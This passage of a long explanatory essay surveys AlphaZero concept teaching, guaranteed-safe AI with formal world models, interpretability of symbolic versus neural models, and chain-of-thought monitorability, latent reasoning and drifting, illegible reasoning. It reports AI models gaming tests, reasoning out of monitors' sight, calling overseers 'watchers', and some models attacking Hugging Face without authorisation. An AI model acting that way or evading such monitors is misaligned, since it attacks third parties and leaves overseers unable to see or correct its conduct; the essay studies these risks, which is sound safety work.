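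To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues used positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, slightly different in strength, disagreed about the best move. They tested whether each candidate concept was useful to a learner by teaching it to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions. They trained this earlier version on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

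They then checked whether the remaining concepts were new. They compared the network's internal activity on positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both stages.

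That is a reasonable way to look for new ideas, but it can't prove that no player knows them. A grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games. The comparison also depends on how AlphaZero's network represents human games, and the network may represent some human ideas poorly.

### Teaching four grandmasters with puzzles

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept in each stage. The players first tried to find the best move without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and continuations, and finally took a test with new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts for them, or told them which puzzles belonged together.

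| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 percentage points |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The published gain for the fourth player is 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

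One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, waited for Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The detour drew Black's pawn to h6 and weakened the king, though it seemed to waste a move. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would have lost without the pawn on h6. The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two afterwards.

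The improvement is encouraging, but the study was too small to establish how much the players learned. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of uncertainty) of 0.12. If they calculated that error across the 13 concepts, it should be at least 0.3, based on their own counts. The gain would probably still be more than chance, but the estimate would be much less precise than reported.

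The study also had no control group of players who spent the same time on other positions. The grandmasters may have learned only that AlphaZero's answer is usually surprising, and started to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues recognise this possibility but consider it less likely with players who routinely look for non-obvious ideas. That is plausible, but they could have checked by adapting their test on the earlier version of AlphaZero. They could have given some grandmasters AlphaZero's analysis of random positions and compared the scores, although a comparison among only four players would have settled little.

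An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure how often the players agreed with AlphaZero. Nobody tested whether the players won more games afterward.

### An equation anyone can use, or a skill few people have

Lemos and colleagues obtained an equation that a student can learn in an afternoon and an engineer can put into a program. Physicists learned nothing new from it, because they already knew Newton's law. The dark-matter formula is a better test of whether people can learn from such an equation, but so far it mainly summarizes numbers from a simulation. Physicists would still have to work out why it holds.

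The grandmasters seem to have gained a skill, but nobody has written down what it is. Schut and colleagues describe one concept as using threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive purposes, often by improving piece placement. They admit it isn't immediately clear what the example puzzles have in common. They also point out that any description in ordinary words will make a new concept sound like an old one. Naur thought programmers' understanding was also something they could use but not fully write down.

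Without a description of the concept, it is hard to tell what a player has learned. If a grandmaster finds AlphaZero's move, an observer can't easily tell whether the player applied the concept or calculated the move. The observer also can't look up the kinds of position in which the concept stops working, whereas the astronomer could see from Kepler's equation that it ignores mass.

The puzzles are still a useful record. Schut and colleagues published all the puzzles they used with the grandmasters, so other players can study them, and coaches already teach chess through sets of puzzles on a theme. Players can't get more examples from AlphaZero itself, because its code and games are proprietary. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. A player could then find out why a natural move fails, which a fixed set of solutions may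 not show.

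## World models written as programs to prove an AI safe

Astronomers can use Newton's law to predict how a planet would move even if no one has seen one like it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose building much larger models to predict how an AI system's actions could affect the world. Before the system acts, a computer would use such a model to prove that the risk of harm is below an agreed limit. They don't think testing alone is enough, because testers can miss serious faults. They point out that users found ways round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

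### A model, a specification and a proof

The proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings and how the system's actions affect them. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a program that proves the system meets the specification, or at least puts a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

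Without a world model, the verifier could only prove things about the system's output. It could show that a medical program never recommends more than 50 milligrams of a drug, but not that 50 milligrams is safe for the patient.

The size of the world model depends on the job. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of translating a program from C to Rust, which is much like Sumner's port of Bun. For this task, the model only has to describe which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A self-driving car needs a model of other vehicles, pedestrians, roads and weather. A system that gives medical advice needs a model of the human body.

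People could leave much of this unread. The AI system can remain a black box. The proof can also be too long to read, because people only have to understand the program that checks it, which may be a few hundred lines long. Mathematicians rely on Lean's kernel in the same way.

Dalrymple and colleagues say that people must be able to trust the world model, so it should ideally be understandable. They rank world models from level 0, where there is no model, to level 5, where none is needed because the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is only level 1. At level 2, a machine learns a range of cause-and-effect models, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. Level 3 requires human experts to audit the model in full, and level 4 requires a proof that the model is consistent with the laws of physics.

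### Why the proof is only as good as the model

Suppose the verifier proves that, according to the model, the probability of harm is at most e. Let d be the total variation distance between the model's predictions and reality, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Harm is an event, so its real probability can be higher than the model's by at most d:

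```
real probability of harm ≤ probability in the model + d ≤ e + d
```

If e is one in a million and d is 0.01, the real probability could be as high as 0.010001, or about 1 per cent. Improving the proof until e is zero would make almost no difference, whereas halving the model's error would halve the limit. If the model is accurate except that it omits a type of accident with a 1 per cent chance of happening, the proof will still be valid, but the risk will be about 1 per cent.

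The formula is stricter than necessary if d includes irrelevant errors, such as a power station model's wrong predictions about what the staff will have for lunch. It is enough to measure d over the events relevant to the specification, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model can leave out a great deal.

However, a very small d is difficult to measure by experiment. If an accident doesn't happen in 300 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below about 1 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without an accident. For rare disasters, confidence in the model therefore has to come mostly from knowing how things work, which is the best reason for wanting a model that experts can examine.

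Errors also build up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model whose probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε. If a proof shows that a system is safe in the model for n steps, the probability that it is safe in reality is at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of one in 10,000 per step, this lower bound is 99 per cent after 100 steps and 37 per cent after 10,000, which is about 14 months if each step is an hour.

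Errors in a world model matter more when an AI system uses the model to search for good plans. Suppose the system compares 1,000 plans and the model is right about 999 of them. If the model wrongly rates the remaining plan as safe and the quickest, the system will choose it. The model therefore has to be accurate about the plan the system selects, not just on average.

One way to reduce d is to predict less. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. For a self-driving car, the model could say that a pedestrian may step into the road at any moment, without estimating how likely this is. Anyone can read and check that assumption. But the car then has to drive slowly near every pedestrian, and if the list of possibilities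 is too broad, the verifier may find no plan that is both safe and useful.

Critics say the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system could be dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Their first argument is convincing. The second shows only that some accurate model could exist, perhaps inside a neural network, not that people could read it or a verifier could handle it.

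### From reading every line to auditing assumptions

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, had described an earlier version of the plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He hoped that a group of people could fully understand the world model, in the way people understand existing science. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), an explanation that Dalrymple proofread, Kolly and Segerie wrote that people would verify the model line by line. They compared the model to a combination of Google Earth and two video games.

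Dalrymple knew that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. One of his answers was to cite Google's several billion lines of code, and he said at least three people had reviewed every line. At 400 lines an hour, reading a billion lines three times would take about 3,750 person-years, or under four years for a thousand experts.

That would be a huge project but not an impossible one. Reviewing a world model is harder, though, because the reviewer has to judge whether each line matches the world, which can't be determined from the text alone. The mathematics was also very difficult. Kolly and Segerie report researcher Vanessa Kosoy's estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the theory of uncertainty that the plan used.

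The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, took up the plan in 2024 with Dalrymple as programme director. The programme, *Safeguarded AI*, has £59 million in funding, according to its page on ARIA's website. Dalrymple has since become its technical adviser, and his successor, Nora Ammann, published a new plan in May 2026.

Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to building general tools for modelling and proof. International agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper" had also become less likely. ARIA has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is instead spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that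 widely used software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in 2027.

Software is a sensible place to start because engineers design computers to follow precise rules, which a model can describe very accurately. Ammann gives the example of seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs may have been correct, but they did not cover how the chips behaved.

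The 2026 plan would also store programs, specifications and proofs in a database, as structured objects rather than text files. Many AI agents could search and edit them at once, and the database could reject a change that came without a valid proof. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational database, which Edgar Codd introduced in 1970, but expects AI agents to be the heaviest users. People would concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, with tools to look for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. They would have far less to read than Kolly and Segerie described three years earlier.

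### Are symbols easier to read than a neural network?

Dalrymple and colleagues want an explicit model partly because they expect people to understand it better than a neural network. John Wentworth (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this advantage is an illusion. He starts with a textbook diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The words make the diagram look easy to understand, but the mathematics doesn't use them. The same equations could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep and, through it, the next day's work. If random strings replace the words, the model makes the same predictions, but a reader can no longer tell what it is about.

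Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean finding out what its parts correspond to in the world. A researcher has to test whether a neuron detects trees, and also has to test whether a variable labelled "tree" represents them. He thinks unlabelled networks may be safer in one respect, because people can see that they don't understand them.

A wrong label could make a safety proof misleading. Suppose a machine learns a model of a chemical plant from years of records in which no valve ever stuck. The model has a variable called `valve_closed`, but it actually tracks whether the controller has sent the command to close the valve. In the records the two always agreed. A verifier proves that gas can't escape while `valve_closed` is true, and an engineer reads the statement and approves it. If the valve later sticks open after a command to close, gas will escape even though the variable is true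 and the proof is still valid. If the variable had been called `x17`, the engineer would at least have had to ask what it measured.

A reviewer of Wentworth's post agreed about labels but thought the title overstated the point. A method that solves a problem with five unlabelled numbers is easier to interpret than a network that needs 5,000, but if the figures are a trillion and a quadrillion, people can't read either. Symbolic models tend to need fewer parts, which helps while they are small, but a model of everything an advanced AI system might affect would be large.

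Defenders of symbolic models reply that people already use models too large for one person to understand. The game engine Unity simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates epidemics. A user can change one assumption and see the effect without reading the rest of the model. Even when the variables' names are meaningless, a reader can often see which variables depend on which.

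These examples show that a model can be useful without anyone understanding all of it. They are weaker evidence about machine-generated models, because people designed each part of Unity or GLEAMviz to represent something specific. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a program, which might be readable because language models learned from code written by people. Such a program would probably have sensible names, but somebody would still have to test whether each name matched what it represented, such as whether `valve_closed` meant that the valve was closed.

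*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, by the blogger 1a3orn (2023), defends neural networks more directly. Brains and large networks both consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, and nobody has built general intelligence in any other way. 1a3orn argues that networks made of matrices (grids of numbers) are the easiest of the known options to study. Their operations happen in a fixed order, and researchers can copy every number exactly. In a brain, neurons fire at different times, and even measuring the strength of one connection is difficult.

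1a3orn also thinks that networks are hard to understand mainly because of what they have learned. Any system that could predict all human writing as well as GPT-4 would need to represent almost everything people write about, so it would be hard to understand whatever its form. That is plausible for language, but it isn't true of everything. A network and a short equation can both predict planetary orbits, and the equation is far easier to read. Nobody knows how much else can be predicted by a model that is so easy to read.

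Access to every number also doesn't guarantee control. 1a3orn cites an experiment in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Ruthenis (2023), in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, points out that the edit worked in only one direction. The model wrote about the tower as if it stood in Rome, but when it wrote about Rome it didn't mention the tower. In a well-organised database, one edit would have changed the results of looking up either the tower or Rome.

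### Compressing the world into a program

Thane Ruthenis, an independent researcher, wants to build a world model that has this kind of organisation from the start. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes a model with no AI agent attached. People would study it for knowledge that could make advanced AI safe, such as a method for fully understanding neural networks. Ruthenis expects interpreting it to be like understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook. That would be hard work, but of a kind people already know how to do.

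Ruthenis starts from how people cope with complexity. A biologist can understand a body in terms of organs, organs in terms of tissues, and tissues in terms of cells, without thinking about all the cells at once. Ruthenis believes this works because the world itself has this layered structure, and that a program could find the structure by compressing data.

For example, if a thousand thermometers hang in the same room, a program can save space by storing the room's temperature once, plus each thermometer's small deviation from it, instead of a thousand full readings. The program then represents a quantity that people also use, without being given the concept of a room. Ruthenis hopes that a powerful enough method would find cells, people and economies in the same way. To keep the model readable, he would measure its length when written in a language people know, such as Python. If the model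 needed unfamiliar concepts, the shortest way to define them should be a chain of simple steps that a reader could follow from the beginning.

The approach's weak point is its assumption that short descriptions are readable. The Riemann proof gives reason to doubt this, since its readable edition is much longer than its compact one. Ruthenis expects some trouble like this and thinks practical adjustments could fix it. There is also no working system to test. He says he has not yet formalised how the program would recognise a familiar object in a new form, and has barely begun to work out how it would divide raw data into suitable examples.

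Commenters also doubted that people could understand the finished model. One cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, which implies that very powerful prediction programs must be very complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is too complex for anyone to hold in mind, yet people use it easily because they look up only what they need. Legg's theorem limits how short the whole model can be, but it doesn't prevent the model from having short, separate parts.

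The Wikipedia comparison works better for looking up a fact than for safety, because a plan may be harmful only through a combination of facts from different places. Ruthenis himself argued in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that everything is connected to everything else, and that nobody can always predict which facts will matter to a goal. A model with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts, and one with 10,000 has nearly 50 million. Good organisation would remove most of these connections, but somebody would have to establish which were safe to ignore.

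Experts who can study these models are also scarce, and their number grows slowly, while growing computing power lets computers build larger models. AI systems could do much of the reading, but people would then need a reason to trust their reports.

### Using a model that nobody has read in full

Nobody could understand the whole of a model with millions of variables, but people could still check it part by part, query it and use it in proofs.

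Checking the model in parts would let a valve engineer compare the valve section with maintenance records and leave the weather to meteorologists. But small errors would add up. If a model has 200 parts that run one after another, and each gives predictions within 0.0001 of reality whatever happened in the earlier parts, the whole model's predictions are within 200 × 0.0001, or 0.02, of reality. Even a perfect proof about the model could then only limit the probability of harm to 2 per cent.

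Experts who each check one part of a model may also miss the links between parts. Suppose a plant has two pumps, each with a one in 1,000 chance of failing during a storm. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail in one storm in a million. But if the pumps fail only when the same flood reaches both, they will fail together in one storm in 1,000. A specialist could confirm the failure rate of each pump without noticing that one flood can disable both.

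Asking what the model predicts in a specific situation is often the easiest way to find such a mistake, though someone has to think of the question first. An engineer could ask what would happen if a flood reached the pump room, or if a valve stuck open, without reading any code. The engineer could also put these questions to a neural network that simulates the plant. With a symbolic model, though, the engineer could trace a surprising answer back through the calculation and discover, after a few minutes of reading, that `valve_closed` depends only on the command.

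A proof also covers the cases in the model that nobody thought to check. Proofs are possible for neural networks too. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and about a million in 2022. But Dalrymple and colleagues say that verification tools work better on models made of separate, understandable parts. Readable structure can therefore help a computer verify a model even when no person reads it.

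None of this protects against anything the model leaves out, so both plans also compare the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs. If a sensor shows the pressure in the plant rising when the model predicts it will fall, a simpler backup controller can take over. Ammann describes this as an additional layer of defence. It works only if a warning sign appears early enough to act on before the harm occurs.

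A symbolic model would also help investigators after an accident. davidad's 2022 draft included a system for recording who had reviewed each part of the model and where reviewers disagreed. Investigators could look up the assumption that failed, find out who had accepted it, and correct it without rebuilding the rest.

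## The written reasoning of language models

A language model writes its chain of thought mainly for its own use, whereas a world model would be a record for other people and programs to consult. The language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on those before it. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result in its next step, so the text can be useful even if no person sees it.

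*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's written reasoning as a form of working memory. A transformer chooses each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers can send their results back to earlier ones only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the next input. This limits how many steps the model can carry out in sequence before it has to write something. Under the Collatz rule, for example, the number 27 takes 111 steps to reach 1. A transformer with 80 layers that carried out one step per layer couldn't reach 1 before writing its first token, unless it had memorised the result. If it wrote down the number it had reached, it could continue from there.

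Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. This training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever it did to reach a correct final answer. In the simplest form, the reward depends only on that answer. The model is then under no direct pressure to make its reasoning look good, so the reasoning may contain things that a polished answer would leave out. But the model is also not rewarded for writing reasoning that people can follow.

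### Legible, faithful and informative

Suppose a model has to count the days from 3 March to 20 May. It writes that 28 days remain in March, and that adding 30 for April and 20 for May makes 78. This reasoning is legible because a person can read it and follow the sum.

The text is faithful if it describes how the model got its answer. To test this, a researcher could change 28 to 27 in the text and let the model continue. If it then answers 77, it was using the text. If it still answers 78, it either noticed the mistake or got the answer from somewhere else. Legible text can be unfaithful. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time, so something other than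 the arguments was probably deciding the answer.

Written reasoning is informative if it helps a reader predict what the model will do. For example, a model working on a program might write that the tests try only three inputs and that it will return the three expected results. A reader can then predict that the program will fail on a fourth input, without knowing how the network arrived at the plan. If the model writes only "I will now write the function", that may be true, but the reader learns almost nothing. Safety researchers care most about whether the reasoning is informative, because they want to catch bad behaviour and can often do so from an incomplete account.

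### How much a token can carry

Text can carry far less information than a network's internal state. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000 bits, or about 17. Inside the model, the same position is represented by a vector, which is a list of numbers. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has a raw capacity of 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. Ordinary prose conveys fewer than 17 bits per token because it is partly predictable. A word that a reader could have predicted with 90 per cent confidence conveys only about 0.15 bits.

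The comparison exaggerates what a model would gain by giving up text. Many of the possible vectors differ too little for the next layer to treat them differently, and the network would have to learn to use the rest. Tokens also aren't the only link between one position and the next. While processing a new token, each layer of an ordinary transformer can draw on vectors that the layers below it produced for earlier tokens. Only information going from the last layers back to the first has to pass through a token. But a model that could send back a vector instead would lose much less of what it had computed, so developers who want cheaper or better reasoning have an obvious reason to try it.

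### Reasoning passed on as vectors

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes explicit reasoning, in which a sequence of tokens comes between the question and the answer, from latent reasoning, in which the model never puts that part into words. In the version that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes, the model feeds the vector from its last layer straight back in, sometimes after a learned adjustment:

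```
explicit:  last layer → choose a token → look up the token's vector → first layer
latent:    last layer → adjust the vector (optional) → first layer
```

After a set number of such steps, the model starts writing its answer in ordinary tokens. Two well-known methods teach a model to reason in vectors. According to *Thinking Without Words* (2026), Coconut replaces more and more of the written reasoning with vectors during training, while CODI teaches a model to compress its own written reasoning into vectors.

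Some recent results favour reasoning in vectors. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) reports higher pass rates than written reasoning, with much less computation for the intermediate steps. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) found mixed results. With 100 attempts at each question, latent reasoning was more likely to get at least one right. But when the most common answer counted as the model's choice, it was around 3 to 4 per cent less accurate than written reasoning after longer stretches of latent steps. Both results are possible because a model that gives the right answer 10 times in 100 and the same wrong answer 30 times has found the solution, but the right answer does not count as its choice.

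The same study tested whether vectors keep more possibilities open than words do. Latent reasoning produced more varied answers overall, but the variety grew slightly over the first few latent steps and then shrank. The model was apparently discarding options along the way, so the extra capacity of a vector does not simply hold more alternatives.

Both the flow-matching and the normalizing-flow methods still need text, because they learn from written chains of thought, which they turn into vectors. The finished model may write no reasoning, but its training depends on written reasoning that no person may ever have read. *Thinking Without Words* aims for a similar reduction in words without using vectors. It proposes an abstract chain of thought made of discrete tokens, which a reader could see but not understand.

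A more practical change is to run some layers repeatedly before the model writes each token. This design is called a looped transformer, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses a limited form of it. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...*, reports that looped transformers in some studies matched the performance of ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Several of the experts he quotes worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

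Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers doesn't suppress visible reasoning. It adds computation before each token, as extra layers would, and a larger ordinary model might also write fewer intermediate steps. Kahn's claim that the final answer is the only natural-language output of a looped model is therefore too strong as a general rule. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post also includes an AI-written summary of the research literature, in which the number of loops falls as models grow, from about 32 in a model with 3.5 billion weights to two in one with 20 billion. If that pattern holds, a rapid move to hundreds of loops looks unlikely.

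Depth per token may be the wrong measure, though. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* notes that some looped designs let early passes over a new token use what late passes stored for previous tokens. Information could then return to the early layers without going through the text, so the argument from working memory would no longer hold for those models.

### Evidence that written reasoning is drifting

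Even when a model reasons in tokens, people may not be able to follow what it writes. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) tested 14 models on hard science questions. Of the ten trained to reason with reinforcement learning, all except the six Claude models sometimes produced illegible text before returning to normal prose for the answer. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek's R1 began sensibly, later wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", and ended in a mixture of languages and unrelated words.

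To score legibility, Jose divided the reasoning into pieces of about 5,000 characters and had another language model, GPT-4o, grade each one. Higher scores meant less legible text, and he considered anything above 5 difficult to monitor. Later pieces scored worse than earlier ones, and harder questions led to worse scores even after he allowed for length. The model from which DeepSeek had trained R1 almost never wrote illegibly, which suggested that reinforcement learning was the cause.

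Jose also tested whether the strange passages helped. He cut the reasoning of another model, QwQ, at the point where it first scored 6 or more, and made the model answer from what was left. It gave 36 per cent more wrong answers. The illegible text may have been useful, but the cut also stopped the model before it had finished reasoning. A better test would cut equally long legible reasoning at the same point and see whether wrong answers rose as much. When Jose sampled 100 answers to each question, legibility and correctness were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.061. He concluded that the models were probably making some use of the text but had not found a better language to reason in.

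A later check undermined the most striking part of this evidence. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist ran Jose's code on the same model with a different hosting company. R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3, the share of responses scoring 5 or more fell from 34.9 to 0.5 per cent, and wrong answers fell from 40.3 to 28.8 per cent. The original host had probably set up the model badly, and this, rather than training, caused much of the gibberish. Jose found this convincing and accepted that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He also mentioned complaints that the grader gave high scores to text that was merely hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing the effect in open models and using a language model as the judge.

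Bad hosting by an outside company is less likely to explain odd reasoning in OpenAI's own models. A September 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, found that OpenAI's model o3 used a peculiar vocabulary in its reasoning. Jose quotes one passage that includes "Now lighten disclaim overshadow overshadow intangible." Some of the words seem to have meaning. In other passages, the model used "watchers" for the people overseeing it, so a reader who has seen enough examples can learn part of the vocabulary.

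Training experiments show that this kind of drift is at least possible. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained small models on mathematics and found that several set-ups, especially those with more randomness in word choice, produced nonsensical tokens along with high accuracy. When the reward depends only on the answer, nonsense in the reasoning doesn't lower it as long as the answer is right.

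In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) measure how far a model's probabilities for each combination of reasoning and answer drift from those of human language. They prove that this drift can't exceed some finite amount when the model learns to imitate a fixed set of written examples, but that rising rewards guarantee no such limit when training rewards only the answer. They also report that models drift more on tasks that are new to them than on tasks they could already partly do, and that separate training runs develop different habits even when they start from the same model and use the same data.

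Sullivan and Koller's most worrying theorem is that limiting drift also limits the reward a model can earn. It is weaker than it sounds, because drift is measured on the answer as well as the working. Suppose people get a problem right nine times in ten, whatever working they write, and a model's working is indistinguishable from theirs. If the model gives the wrong answer only once in 1,000 attempts, its drift is about 0.37. At one in a million the drift is about 1.06, and it grows without limit as the errors disappear, although the working is as readable as before. Sullivan and Koller recognise that the answers alone can account for the drift, but they argue that this still counts. They say that if a model writes human-like working and then gives the right answer on problems people usually get wrong, its words must mean something different from what people mean by them. But the model could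 instead write a new, correct argument in plain English, which would be unlike most human attempts and still legible.

Experiments so far have given mixed results on whether keeping reasoning readable makes models less accurate. DeepSeek found that penalizing an early version of R1 for mixing languages made its reasoning easier to read but the model less accurate. The Claude models in Jose's study reasoned legibly and still performed very well, though he notes that they may have had less of this kind of training than other leading models.

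### The case for keeping reasoning readable

Korbak and his co-authors, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want developers to preserve readable reasoning while models still produce it. Models currently have to write down some of their reasoning to do hard tasks, and they tend to write it down even when they don't have to. An automated monitor can read that text and flag signs of misbehaviour, which models often state openly. People can also use the text to find faults in a test, such as a bug in the tools that causes a model to fail.

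The text is also useful after an accident. In July 2026 several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without authorisation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Presumably no human read most of that text when the models wrote it.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easy each model is to monitor, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to release. If training makes the reasoning less informative, for instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version. They do not recommend showing the reasoning to users. If users saw it, developers might feel pressure to train it to look respectable, which would make it a worse guide to what the model was doing.

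They acknowledge the weaknesses of the approach. Harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety, because a model may do the important reasoning internally without writing it down. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and more capable models will be able to do more without writing anything. A strict rule against training the reasoning directly could also exclude methods that would make models reason more safely.

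OpenAI has since reported a decline of the kind they feared. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model's monitorability is lower than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how OpenAI measured this. After Astra performed a task, a second model read its reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done, and OpenAI compared that answer with the known one. Some questions were about whether a hint had influenced Astra, and others about which steps it had taken to solve a problem.

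Most of the decline in ordinary use came from shorter and less informative reasoning, including more cases with hardly any text. Astra can also do more than earlier models without writing its reasoning down. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought, though not in every test. Strange vocabulary was not the main problem, so even a monitor that could read the text perfectly would have had less information.

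The company's other tests suggest that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, and monitors that saw only its actions did better than they had with Sol. Good behaviour in tests is reassuring, but it doesn't replace the reasoning, because an observer who sees only a poor result often can't tell whether it was deliberate or an honest mistake. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses beyond some limit, which it hasn't disclosed, unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well. It is also studying alternatives, such as reading a model's internal activity directly.

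### Translation by a second model

If people can't read a model's reasoning, another model might translate it for them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training a model to do this. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) leaves it to future research to find out how well an AI monitor can understand reasoning that people can't. Translation may work, because a word like "watchers" keeps a fairly steady meaning that a translator could learn from context. But if separate training runs drift in different directions, as Sullivan and Koller report, each new model may need its own translator, since even a closely related model might not understand its reasoning.

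A good paraphrase can make a model's reasoning legible again, but it can't make that reasoning faithful, and it may hide that it isn't. Jose suggests that some illegible tokens might help a model without containing any of its reasoning, perhaps because they give it more passes through its layers. If so, a fluent translator would probably still turn those tokens into something sensible, even though they contained nothing to translate. The AI-written prose versions of the Riemann proof could also be mistranslations, but the Lean code still guarantees the theorem, whereas no kernel can confirm that a paraphrase matches what a language model computed.

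Researchers could also test a translator by replacing the original reasoning with the paraphrase and checking whether the model still reaches the same answers. Success would show that the paraphrase contains enough to solve the problem, but the translator might have solved the problem itself. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* applies a related test to ordinary reasoning, checking whether weaker models can use what a stronger one wrote.

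As a control to help rule that out, researchers could give the translator the same question and answer with illegible text from an unrelated problem. A capable translator could write out the arithmetic for the count of days between March and May from the question alone. If its account were just as detailed and convincing with the wrong text, its paraphrase of the right text would be no evidence of what the first model had been doing.

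## Taking a language model apart with interpretability tools

Researchers can record every number inside a language model as it runs, and change any of them to see what happens, but it is hard to work out what the numbers mean. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Interpretability tools try to break this activity into parts that people can name. If that worked completely, the named parts and the connections between them could be the readable description that a trained network lacks.

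### Splitting the activity into features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's activity using a few features from a very large set. Its encoder converts the activity at one point in the model, a list of numbers x, into a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero. Each feature has a direction, which is a pattern of activity in the original model. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds the results to get x̂, an approximation of x.

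```
encoder:  f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
decoder:  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
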